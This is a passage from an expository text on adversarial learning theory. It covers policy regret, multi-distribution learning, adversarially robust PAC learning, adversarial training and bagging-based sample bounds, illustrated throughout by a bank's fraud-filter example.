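The bank's policy regret for the year is $990,000. For an oblivious adversary, policy regret and ordinary regret are equal.

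No learner can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, let y be a choice the learner makes in the first round with probability p > 0. The adversary causes no loss in that round. If the learner chose y, the adversary causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, it never causes any loss. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), but always choosing something other than y would have incurred no loss. Ordinary regret is zero because every choice in a given round incurs the same loss. The learner can't avoid this problem because it must make its first choice without knowing which choice the adversary will punish.

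Learning becomes possible again if the adversary's response depends only on the current round and the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues make an ordinary low-regret algorithm keep each choice for a block of rounds, then give it the average loss for the block. If the bank tries each filter for ten weeks at a time, it loses an average of at most $32,500 a week with the strict filter and at least $45,000 with the lenient one, so it can see which is better. In general, this method turns an algorithm with regret on the order of √T into one with policy regret on the order of T^(2/3), even if the learner sees only the loss of the choice it made.

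Low policy regret can require high ordinary regret. If the bank always uses the strict filter, its policy regret is zero, but its ordinary regret is $1.56 million, because the lenient filter would have lost nothing in weeks when the ring stayed away. To keep ordinary regret low, the bank would have to use the lenient filter almost every week, which would bring the attacks back. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two goals can conflict in this way. For a bank that can commit to a filter, policy regret is the better guide, because it reflects the money the bank would actually have saved.

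### Weaker adversaries

If the adversary can't choose labels freely, the learner can do much better. Ben-David and colleagues consider labels that come from a hypothesis in the class but are each flipped at random with probability at most γ, where γ is below 1/2. The learner's expected number of errors, measured against the true labels, is then at most

ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

Suppose a quarter of all fraud reports are wrong and the adversary may still choose the inputs. With 1,024 thresholds, the learner makes at most 52 errors on average over 10,000 transfers, even though about 2,500 of the labels are false.

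Restricting the inputs instead can make a class with infinite Littlestone dimension learnable. In *Learning with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, Lazaric and Munos (2012) draw the inputs independently from a fixed distribution and let an oblivious adversary choose the labels. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will buy a product. The mix of customers is stable, but their preferences can change abruptly when a competitor launches a new product.

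The regret in this setting is on the order of √(dT log T), where d is now the VC dimension. A class of VC dimension d can label T inputs in only about T^d ways, and the learner needs only one hypothesis per labeling. Thresholds, for example, can label 10,000 different amounts in just 10,001 ways. If the learner knew the amounts in advance, multiplicative weights would keep its regret below 215. Since it doesn't, Lazaric and Munos have it choose hypotheses using the inputs seen so far and update the selection from time to time. This works because future inputs come from the same distribution.

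Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, show more generally that how the inputs arise largely determines how hard the problem is, no matter how the adversary picks the labels. They also study adversaries with limited control over the inputs. A constrained adversary might have a limit on how far its inputs can move in total, and a smoothed adversary chooses an input, then nature adds random noise to it.

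Nika Haghtalab, Tim Roughgarden and Abhishek Shetty give a general result for smoothed adversaries in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021). In each round, a smoothed adversary chooses a distribution under which no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed base distribution. If the base is uniform between $0 and $1,000 and σ is 0.01, the adversary can restrict its inputs to a $10 range of amounts, but not to a narrower one. Its midpoint strategy against thresholds stops working after about seven rounds, when the interval it needs to hit is less than $10 wide.

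They prove that regret is at most on the order of √(dT log(T/σ)), where d is the VC dimension, even if the adversary adapts to everything in earlier rounds. The proof replaces each of the adversary's inputs with a batch of roughly (log T)/σ independent draws from the base distribution, chosen so that the batch almost certainly contains the input. All the inputs then belong to a longer random list that doesn't depend on how either side plays, and the hypothesis class can label that list in only a limited number of ways.

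Because σ appears only inside a logarithm, even a very slight restriction on the adversary helps. If transfers are in whole cents up to $1,000, every adversary meets the condition with σ = 1/100,000, even one that makes every fraudulent transfer exactly $612. The natural logarithm of 1/σ is about 11.5, the same as the ln N that multiplicative weights would give for 100,000 thresholds.

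## When the adversary picks one of several distributions

Another way to restrict the adversary is to limit it to a short list of distributions. Suppose a fraud ring can send transfers through any of 20 payment channels, such as wires, cards and mobile apps, and each channel has its own distribution of honest and fraudulent transfers. The bank has to use one filter for all the channels, and the ring picks the channel where that filter does worst. The bank doesn't know the distributions, but it can pay investigators to label a random transfer from any channel it names.

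A learner with a labeled sample from each distribution on the list can play the minimax strategy for the game in which the samples replace the distributions. A commenter on Carey's 2017 post, *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, suggested proving that this strategy is also approximately minimax in the real game if the VC dimension is finite. The theory of multi-distribution learning answers that question, although its papers start from other problems, such as organisations that want to train one model together.

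### The goal

Let D_1, ..., D_k be the distributions, and write L_i(h) for the expected loss of h on D_i. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, define success as finding an ĥ, which may be a mixture, such that with probability at least 1 − δ

max over i of L_i(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of max over i of L_i(h) + ε.

When k = 1, this is the ordinary agnostic PAC guarantee. If ĥ is a mixture, the adversary must again choose a distribution before the learner draws a hypothesis.

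The benchmark is the worst-case loss of the best single hypothesis in the class. For the two filters and two kinds of fraud, that is 0.6, even though a mixture achieves 0.433. The benchmark also depends on the hardest distribution. If one channel's labels are so unreliable that every filter errs at least 30% of the time there, a filter that errs 30% of the time on every other channel can still meet the guarantee.

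### Sampling every distribution equally

The theorem in the comment is true, and its proof is a small extension of the argument for empirical risk minimisation. If the learner draws about (d + log(k/δ))/ε² examples from each distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ, training loss and expected loss differ by at most ε/2 for every hypothesis on every distribution, and so for every mixture of hypotheses. By the same chain of inequalities as before, the mixture with the lowest worst-case training loss has a worst-case expected loss within ε of the lowest possible. The total sample size is on the order of dk/ε², ignoring logarithms. Awasthi and colleagues note that a learner who fixes the samples in advance needs a total of this order.

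The comment also notes that linear programming can solve zero-sum games. This works when the table of losses is small, but here the program could need a variable for every way the class can label the sample. A class with d = 50 can label 100,000 inputs in as many as 10^185 ways.

### Sampling where the hypothesis fails

A learner can save both data and computation by deciding what to sample as it goes, which researchers call on-demand sampling. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an algorithm that works as follows:

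1. Give each distribution a weight of 1/k.
2. Add to a store of examples until the number from each distribution is in proportion to the highest weight that distribution has had so far. Choose the hypothesis h_t in H with the lowest training loss on the weighted mix.
3. Draw fresh examples from each distribution and use them to estimate the loss of h_t there. The stored examples would make h_t look too good, because it was their fit that picked it out.
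4. Multiply each distribution's weight by e^(η × estimated loss), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

After about log(k)/ε² rounds, the algorithm outputs the mixture that draws each of the hypotheses h_1, h_2, ... with equal probability. It uses the class H only to find the hypothesis that best fits some weighted data.

Here is a run with the two filters and two kinds of fraud, using the true losses and η = 0.5:

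| Round | Weight on A | Loss of h1 on the mix | Loss of h2 on the mix | Filter chosen | Its loss on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | h2 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.42 | h2 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.44 | h1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | h2 | 0.6, 0.2 |

The weights return to their starting values every three rounds, so the bank uses h1 a third of the time, which is the mixture that guarantees 0.433. When the bank retrained on an archive of old attacks, it used h1 in 5/12 of the rounds, because the fraudsters always switched completely to the worse kind of fraud, whereas here the weights move in proportion to the losses.

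The proof that this works in general is the repeated-play proof of the minimax theorem with the roles reversed. The adversary now adjusts its mix of distributions gradually, using multiplicative weights, and the learner makes the best response to each mix. The learner's loss on each mix is therefore at most slightly above the lowest worst-case loss of any mixture of hypotheses. Because the adversary has low regret, the learner's average loss on any single distribution is not much higher than its average loss on the mixes.

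Boosting uses the same loop with individual training examples in place of distributions. AdaBoost, by Freund and Schapire, repeatedly raises the weight of each example that the latest hypothesis gets wrong and fits another hypothesis to the reweighted examples. It then takes a weighted vote of the hypotheses. Suppose that for every weighting of the examples, some hypothesis in H has a weighted error of at most 40%. The minimax theorem then implies that some mixture of these hypotheses has at most a 40% chance of error on every example. At least 60% of the mixture classifies each example correctly, so its majority vote makes no errors on the training data.

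### How much data this takes

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao gave an algorithm for the agnostic problem in 2022, and proved that every algorithm needs on the order of (d + k)/ε² examples. The d/ε² term is the number of examples needed to learn even one distribution, and the k/ε² term is roughly the number needed to measure a loss to within ε on each of the k distributions. Zhang and colleagues gave an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the methods for d = 50, k = 20 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

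| Method | Examples needed | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from every distribution | dk/ε² | 100,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 17,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 502,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² | 7,000 |

The bank shouldn't plan on 7,000 labels, though, because with the constants in Zhang and colleagues' proof, the store alone would hold more than three trillion examples. The formulas still show that adding a distribution to the list takes about 1/ε² more examples with on-demand sampling, compared with d/ε² without it.

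The saving depends on how the weights change. If each of the 20 channels had nearly all the weight at some point, the store would have to be about 20 times as large, and on-demand sampling would be pointless. Most of Zhang and colleagues' proof shows that this can't happen. For large weights, the proof uses a counting argument. Raising a weight from 1/8 to 1/4 takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and there are only about log(k)/ε² rounds. At most eight distributions can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time, so only about log k distributions, up to a constant, can ever reach 1/4. Small weights need a much longer argument, but the conclusion is similar. If you add up the highest weight each distribution ever reaches, the total is at most a power of a logarithm.

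A concurrent paper by Peng came close to the same bound, but its algorithm can take exponential time. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) still describes both results as nearly optimal.

### The price of a single hypothesis

As with the two filters, a mixture's guarantee fails if the ring sees which filter the bank has drawn. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) give an extreme example in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*. With 20 channels, their example amounts to 20 filters, each perfect on 19 channels and always wrong on the other. A filter drawn at random has an expected loss of 5% on every channel, but a ring that sees the draw can raise the loss to 100%.

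The bank can find a good single filter in H by sampling every channel equally, since the proof above works for single hypotheses as well as mixtures. This takes dk/ε² samples. Zhang and colleagues prove that on-demand sampling can't improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, if ε is below 1% and d is at least 2 log(8k).

The hard case has one hypothesis, h*, that is best on every distribution, and about 2^d rivals split into k equal groups. The rivals in group i have a loss 8ε higher than that of h* on D_i and the same loss as h* on every other distribution. Only h* meets the guarantee, so the learner has to rule out every rival. Examples from D_i help rule out only the rivals in group i, and ruling out those roughly 2^d/k rivals takes on the order of d/ε² examples. The learner has to do this for all k distributions.

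A learner that can output a mixture of hypotheses can solve the same problem without any data. A hypothesis drawn at random from the whole class has about a 1/k chance of being bad for any given distribution, so its expected loss is only about 8ε/k above the best. With 20 distributions, that is 0.4ε.

The learner could also look for a fixed classifier outside H. A majority vote works for the 20 filters, because 19 of them are right about every transfer. But a majority vote can fail when the distributions disagree about labels. Suppose one distribution labels every input in some set as fraud and another labels the same inputs as honest. A coin flip between flagging everything and flagging nothing is wrong half the time on both. A fixed classifier can match this only by flagging half the inputs, but a majority vote of "everything" and "nothing" flags all or none. With many overlapping sets,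 the classifier would have to split each one evenly, and finding such a split is NP-hard. Larsen and colleagues use this to show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always produce a good fixed classifier, even if it knows all the distributions.

This difficulty goes away if the distributions agree on how likely each label is for each input, as they do in Carey's model, where one labelling rule g applies to everything the adversary chooses. For a finite set of inputs, Larsen and colleagues draw a hypothesis from the mixture separately for each input and permanently use its prediction for that input. Over many inputs the random draws average out, so the loss on each distribution stays close to the mixture's. A few inputs may be common enough for one bad draw to matter, so the algorithm uses about k/ε² extra examples to find them and handle them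 separately. The resulting classifier's loss stays close to the mixture's even if the adversary sees the whole classifier before choosing a distribution.

### How many rounds of sampling

On-demand sampling is slow if the bank has to wait for one batch of labels before ordering the next. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes about log(k)/ε² rounds, or 300 for the 20 channels, ignoring constant factors. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) ask how few rounds are enough.

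For the realizable case, the paper gives an algorithm that succeeds in r rounds using on the order of dk^(2/r)/ε + k/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. It is a version of AdaBoost that treats each distribution as a single example and counts a hypothesis as wrong on it if its loss there is too high. After r rounds, more than half of the hypotheses have low loss on each distribution, by a large enough margin that the majority vote of all the hypotheses does too. With four rounds, the factor of k in the number of examples needed for equal sampling falls to √k. Another form of boosting achieves this in three rounds.

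They also prove that, when d is large enough, every r-round algorithm needs at least on the order of dk^(1/r) examples, up to logarithmic factors. A simplified version of their argument has 100 distributions. One takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each, and the other 89 take 10 each, but the learner doesn't know which is which. In three rounds, it can draw 10 examples from all 100, then 100 from each of the 11 it hasn't learned, then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. In two rounds, it can draw 100 from each distribution, then 1,000 from the one it hasn't learned, for a total of 11,000. In one round, it needs 1,000 from each, for a total of 100,000.

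For the agnostic case, Haghtalab and colleagues modify Zhang and colleagues' algorithm to draw more examples than it immediately needs, so that it has to sample again only when the weights have moved well beyond what the stored examples can support. This reduces the number of rounds to about √k, up to logarithmic factors, however small ε is, without using much more data. It remains open whether a number of rounds that is only logarithmic in k and 1/ε would be enough. Haghtalab and colleagues show that an algorithm achieving this would have to do more with the data than fit hypotheses to weighted mixes and measure losses, which is all that methods of this general kind do.

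### When some labels are wrong

The realizable case needs only about (d + k)/ε examples in total, which is 700 for the 20 channels. For a single distribution, this faster 1/ε rate also holds under moderate noise. If the best hypothesis disagrees with the label at most a quarter of the time on every input, d/ε examples are still enough, up to constants and logarithms. One might therefore expect (d + k)/ε examples to be enough for k such distributions that share the same best hypothesis.

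Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that this is false. With a noise rate of one quarter, the learner needs on the order of

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples. For the 20 channels at ε = 0.1, that is 2,500. At ε = 1% it is about 100,000, which is no better than learning each channel separately, while the noiseless case would take 7,000. Hanashiro and colleagues even allow the learner to use a different classifier for each distribution, so the lower bound also applies to a bank that must use one filter for everything.

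The learner needs extra examples to check its hypothesis on each distribution. It can fit a hypothesis to an equal mix of the distributions and be confident that it does well on at least half of them, but it must then find out which ones. Without noise, a good hypothesis makes almost no errors, so about 1/ε examples from each distribution are enough to tell. With noise, even the best hypothesis appears wrong 25% of the time, and distinguishing 25% from 26% takes on the order of 10,000 examples. The alternative is to learn the distribution from scratch and compare, which takes about d/ε examples. Hanashiro and colleagues show that no better check exists, and that a learner with many distributions can't avoid checking.

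A stricter goal requires the learner to come close to the best possible loss on each distribution individually. Under this goal, high loss on one noisy channel would not make poor results on the other 19 acceptable. But if the learner doesn't know the noise rates, the lower bound rises by a further k√d/ε.

### Adversaries who leave the list

The guarantee covers the k listed distributions and every mix of them, because the loss on a mix is a weighted average of the losses on its parts. It therefore holds however the ring divides its transfers among the 20 channels. It doesn't cover any other distribution. If no fraud on any channel was below $600, a $600 filter can have zero loss on the whole list. But if senders then cut their amounts to $599, the new distribution is neither on the list nor a mix of listed distributions, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

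The bank could add altered frauds to the list if it can foresee and simulate them. This is practical for a few known tricks, since each adds only about 1/ε² examples. But if senders can cut each amount between $600 and $1,000 by any whole number of dollars up to $100, they could follow more than 10^800 different rules, far too many for the bank to list and sample one by one.

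## When each example can be altered within limits

Senders who can cut each amount by up to $100 can produce far more distributions than the bank could list, but their limit is easy to state. A transfer of x dollars can arrive as any amount from x − 100 to x. In general, let U(x) be the set of inputs the adversary can substitute for x. Nature draws an example (x, y) from a fixed distribution D. The adversary, who knows the hypothesis h, chooses a z in U(x) to replace x, and the learner has to predict y from z. The learner knows U and trains on unaltered examples.

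The robust loss of h is the probability that the adversary can cause an error:

R(h) = P over (x, y) from D [h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)].

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define robust PAC learnability by putting R in place of L_D in the ordinary guarantee. For every D, a large enough sample S must satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

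R(A(S)) ≤ min over h in H of R(h) + ε.

The problem is realizable if some hypothesis in H has a robust loss of zero. If U(x) contains only x, the problem reduces to ordinary learning. For images, U(x) usually contains every image that differs from x by at most a small amount in each pixel.

### Minimising the robust training loss

Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) chooses a hypothesis in H that minimises the number of training examples that some allowed alteration would turn into errors. In the bank's sample of 300 transfers, the smallest fraud was $613 and the largest honest payment would typically be about $399. RERM therefore returns a threshold above $399 and no higher than $513. Every threshold in that range has a robust loss of about 0.3% or less, compared with 2.8% for the $613 threshold. The bank found the $513 threshold earlier by watching how senders responded to its filter,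 whereas RERM uses only the original sample and the $100 limit.

The usual justification for RERM is the same as for ordinary training. If the sets of examples on which each hypothesis makes a robust error have a finite VC dimension, the robust training loss is close to the robust loss for every hypothesis at once, and the sample size RERM needs grows linearly with that dimension. For thresholds the dimension is still 1. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) cites a more general bound by Attias and colleagues, under which the dimension is at most about d log k if each input has at most k alterations. This bound depends on the number of options per transfer, which is 101 for a sender working in whole dollars, and not on the 10^800 rules that senders could follow. So even without a special argument for thresholds, the bank would need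 only several times as much data as in ordinary learning.

### Adversarial training

RERM is usually out of reach for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it with adversarial training, which repeats three steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. For each one, search U(x) for an alteration that gives the current network a high loss. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that increase the loss and returns to U(x) whenever it leaves.
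3. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce its loss on the altered examples.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies the third step with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at the worst alteration gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. This distinguishes adversarial training from retraining fully after each attack, which Balcan and colleagues found could cycle. However, the theorem requires the gradient at the worst alteration, which PGD may not find.

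Networks that resist attacks on their training examples often fail to resist attacks on new examples. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), a network learned to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though its loss on attacked training images kept falling. Stopping training early avoids the rise but still leaves a high error rate.

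Versions of adversarial training that use less compute can also lose their robustness suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapses in about half its runs. With a safeguard, the method did not collapse in any of its four runs and classified about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a strong set of attacks.

### Why RERM can fit the sample and still fail

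These failures might come from the networks or from imperfect attacks, but Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that RERM itself can fail. They constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly for a certain U, even when some hypothesis in it has zero robust loss. Its hypotheses have weak points that don't show up in the sample.

For example, suppose there are 30 kinds of fraud, and the bank has one filter for every possible choice of 10 kinds. Each filter catches all undisguised fraud, but each of its 10 chosen kinds has a disguise that gets past that filter and no other. If a fraud ring uses 20 of the 30 kinds equally often, the filter whose chosen kinds are the 10 that the ring never uses has zero robust loss.

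Now suppose the bank's sample contains one fraud of each of 10 kinds. RERM returns a filter with no weak points on those kinds, but 184,756 filters meet that condition. A typical one has weak points on five of the ten kinds the ring uses that the bank hasn't seen, so its robust loss is 25% even though its robust training loss is zero. If the ring chose its 20 kinds at random, no other way of picking one of these filters would do better on average.

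A larger sample would solve the problem when there are 30 kinds. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine versions of every size into a single class, so that no sample size is enough for all distributions.

The VC dimension limits how many patterns of errors the hypotheses in a class can make on a fixed set of inputs. The adversary can choose a different alteration for each hypothesis, so robust errors don't involve a fixed set. In the example, the class has VC dimension 1, but for any 10 of the 30 kinds, some filter makes robust errors on exactly those 10.

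*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a proper learner does succeed if two VC dimensions are finite. The first is that of the hypothesis class. The second is that of a collection containing one set for each hypothesis, made up of the inputs x for which U(x) contains points that the hypothesis labels differently. The paper suggests that this second dimension is finite for most natural classes and kinds of alteration.

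### The first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever U is. Their learner runs RERM on many small subsets of the sample. It then collects every alteration of every training example, possibly infinitely many, and groups those that the resulting hypotheses label identically. This leaves a finite list, and boosting finds a majority vote that is right on all of it. Because the vote fits a large sample but depends on only a few of its examples, it also does well on new examples.

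Up to logarithmic factors, this learner needs d·d*/ε examples in the realizable case, where d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the size of the largest set of hypotheses such that, for each subset, some input gets a 1 from exactly the hypotheses in that subset. For thresholds, d* is 1, because a lower threshold flags every amount that a higher one flags. For half-spaces, d* is about the same as d. For other classes, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d is 10, so the bound on the sample size can be exponential in d.

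### Voting over random subsamples

Two papers removed the exponential factor in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, solved the realizable case in August. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, followed in September with an independent proof that also gives the best bound for the agnostic case. Up to constant factors, the sample sizes are

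(d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

These bounds are the same as for ordinary learning. They hold for every U, and no smaller bound can, because U(x) might contain only x, in which case the problem is ordinary learning.

Both papers use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The learner uses RERM to train many hypotheses on random parts of the sample, then takes their majority vote. In Montasser's version, each part is drawn at random with replacement from an initial stretch of the sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri form each part by keeping each example with probability 1/2.

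Voting works because different RERMs have different weak points. In the example with 30 kinds of fraud, some disguises get past each filter, but each disguise gets past only one, so a vote of any three different filters catches every fraud, disguised or not.

Montasser's proof shows why something similar holds in general. Suppose we choose one alteration for each input in advance. Learning to classify the altered inputs is then an ordinary learning problem. The class still has VC dimension at most d on them, and in the realizable case each RERM correctly classifies the altered version of every example it trained on. By the ordinary theory, a typical RERM then misclassifies few new examples altered by the same rule. This holds for any choice of alterations, including choosing for each input the alteration that the largest share of RERMs misclassify. Therefore, only a few examples can have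 an alteration that half of the RERMs misclassify.

A random RERM may remain likely to have a weak point near a new example, however large the sample is. But the largest share of RERMs that a single alteration can fool becomes small on average as the sample grows. The matching penny gap measures this difference for mixtures of classifiers. A mixture draws a classifier at random, and the draw must stay hidden from the adversary. A majority vote has no such draw, so its guarantee holds even if the adversary knows every hypothesis in the vote.

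### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove their realizable bound by counting subsets. They assume that some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors on a sample of m examples. Training RERM on each of the 2^m subsets A of the sample gives a hypothesis h_A. The learner's classifier is the majority vote of all the h_A.

We can estimate how well this works on new examples by leaving out each example in turn, forming the vote from the other m − 1, and checking whether any alteration of the omitted example makes the vote wrong. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the vote fails at most 60d times, however large m is.

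Let q be the number of omitted examples on which the vote fails. For each such example i, choose one alteration z_i that fools the vote. These q points stay fixed.

1. **Many subsets make many errors.** Half of all subsets omit example i, and these are the subsets that vote when i is left out. At least half of their hypotheses are wrong at z_i, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a hypothesis that is wrong there. On average, then, h_A is wrong at q/4 or more of the fixed points. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce a hypothesis that is wrong at q/5 or more of them. If fewer did, the average would be less than q/16 + (15/16)(q/5), which equals q/4.

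2. **Many of them make the same errors.** By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on q fixed points, as long as q is at least d. So some pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) different subsets.

3. **Few subsets can make those errors.** If a subset contains example i, its hypothesis is right at z_i, because RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it trains on. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all the examples where the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 of these, so at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets omit them all.

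Combining the last two steps gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q can't be too large. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,600, so the inequality fails. In general, it fails once q reaches 60d.

A new example from D is no different from one that the learner left out, so a vote based on m − 1 random examples has an expected robust loss of at most 60d/m. With d = 1, about 6,000 examples bring the expected robust loss down to 1%. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri form a vote from each initial stretch containing at least about a quarter of the sample, then take a majority vote of those votes.

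### The agnostic case

The third step fails when no hypothesis is perfect, because RERM may make errors even on the examples it trains on. A simple majority is also too crude because it ignores how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead use the first two-thirds of the sample to compute a score for each input, the average share of RERMs that label it 1. They use the last third to choose how high the score must be for the classifier to predict 1.

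This method does better than the 1/ε² formula when the best hypothesis is nearly perfect. If the best robust loss in the class is R*, the learner's robust loss exceeds it by at most a constant times

√(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

For d = 10, m = 10,000 and R* = 1%, this bound is about 0.4 percentage points, leaving out the constant and the δ terms. The simpler bound √(d/m) is about 3.2 percentage points.

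Robustness can still require more data for particular distributions. Montasser and colleagues describe an example from Schmidt and colleagues in which the points form two round clusters in n dimensions. Ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs at least about √n/log n. This is consistent with the new bounds, which cover the hardest distribution for each class. Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, so the bounds already allow a number of examples proportional to n.

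In other cases, an adversary makes learning easier. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, only "always 1" and "always 0" are worth considering, even if H contains every possible rule. In the realizable case, a single example shows which is right. Finding a simple formula for the sample size that a given H and U require is still an open problem.

### The cost of computing the vote

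The vote in the counting proof uses every subset of the sample, and a sample of 300 transfers has about 2 × 10^90 subsets. A random selection of them is enough in practice. Montasser proves that his learner needs only on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM, which can all run at the same time.

The table compares the methods in the realizable case for a class with d = 10 and the largest possible d*, at ε = 10%. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the δ terms.

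| Method | Examples | In this case | RERM calls | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | d·d*/ε | 204,700 | m^d | About 10^53 |
| Montasser, 2026 | d/ε | 100 | d* | 2,047 |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, with sampled subsets | d/ε | 100 | m·d* | About 200,000 |

In ordinary learning, three calls to empirical risk minimisation and a majority vote are enough. But Montasser proves that for some classes, a robust learner that gets its hypotheses from RERM needs at least d* calls. With fewer, its robust loss can exceed 20% with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has.

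The proof uses a class so large that RERM is unlikely to return the one perfect hypothesis. It splits the hypotheses that RERM does return into two groups of nearly equal size. If RERM returns fewer than d* hypotheses, the class has an input with true label 1 that fools exactly the first group, and another with true label 0 that fools exactly the second. The first group predicts 0 on both inputs and the second predicts 1 on both, so the hypotheses can't help the learner tell the inputs apart. Montasser also shuffles the inputs at random, which leaves the learner almost no other clue, so it is wrong about half the time whatever it predicts.

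Each call can also be computationally hard. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) shows this for rules that flag an input when a quadratic polynomial in its features is positive. Unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some such rule fits a given sample without robust errors.

Half-spaces are easier. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) gives a polynomial-time RERM algorithm for them in the realizable case. The algorithm needs an efficient procedure that either confirms that a point lies in U(x) or finds a plane separating it from U(x). Even computing the robust loss of one half-space is hard without at least an approximate version of this procedure.

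*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task where some classifier tolerates alterations about as large as the inputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn the task, with or without bagging.

It is unclear how much bagging would help neural networks. The realizable proof requires every RERM to withstand every alteration of every example it trained on, and adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce overfitting. This seems worth trying, though training even a few dozen such networks would take a lot of computation.

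A single RERM call is enough if we accept a weaker guarantee. Ashtiani and colleagues let the adversary move each input by at most r, but compare the learner's error with the error of the best hypothesis against an adversary that can move inputs slightly further. In the realizable case, their learner runs RERM against the stronger adversary, then classifies each input by a majority vote of the resulting hypothesis's predictions over a small region around that input. This removes isolated weak points, as voting over different hypotheses does. But the number of examples in their bound grows with the number of input dimensions, which is over 3,000 for a CIFAR-10 image. Proper learners can still fail under this weaker guarantee.

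### When U is wrong or unknown

All these guarantees depend on U being correct. Ashtiani and colleagues call the focus on one U a major drawback, because a learner can't realistically know it. Suppose the bank sets its threshold at $513 because it expects senders to trim payments by up to $100, but they actually trim by up to $150. Frauds that started below $663 get through, and the bank's loss is about 1.6% instead of 0.3%. Making U too large can also increase the loss, as it did when the bank prepared for an adversary that could move honest payments too.

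A learner that doesn't know U may still be able to use an attack procedure. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a perfect one, which takes a classifier and a labeled example and returns an alteration that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The learner runs the procedure on its current hypothesis at each example in its sample, and treats each successful attack as a counterexample for an online algorithm such as the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

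In the realizable case, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, so the learner eventually has a hypothesis that withstands every attack on its sample. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner whose only knowledge of U comes from a perfect attack procedure can robustly learn a class if and only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds that can be any real number have infinite Littlestone dimension, so they are not learnable this way, although RERM learns them easily when it knows U.

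Perfect attack procedures are usually impractical. With an imperfect one, such as PGD, a similar method protects against future attacks by that procedure, provided it doesn't change. If an attacker keeps adapting, the learner can update its hypothesis after each successful attack. In the realizable case, the Littlestone dimension again limits how many attacks can succeed, as long as the learner finds out about each success and learns the correct label.

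## When the people being classified respond in their own interest

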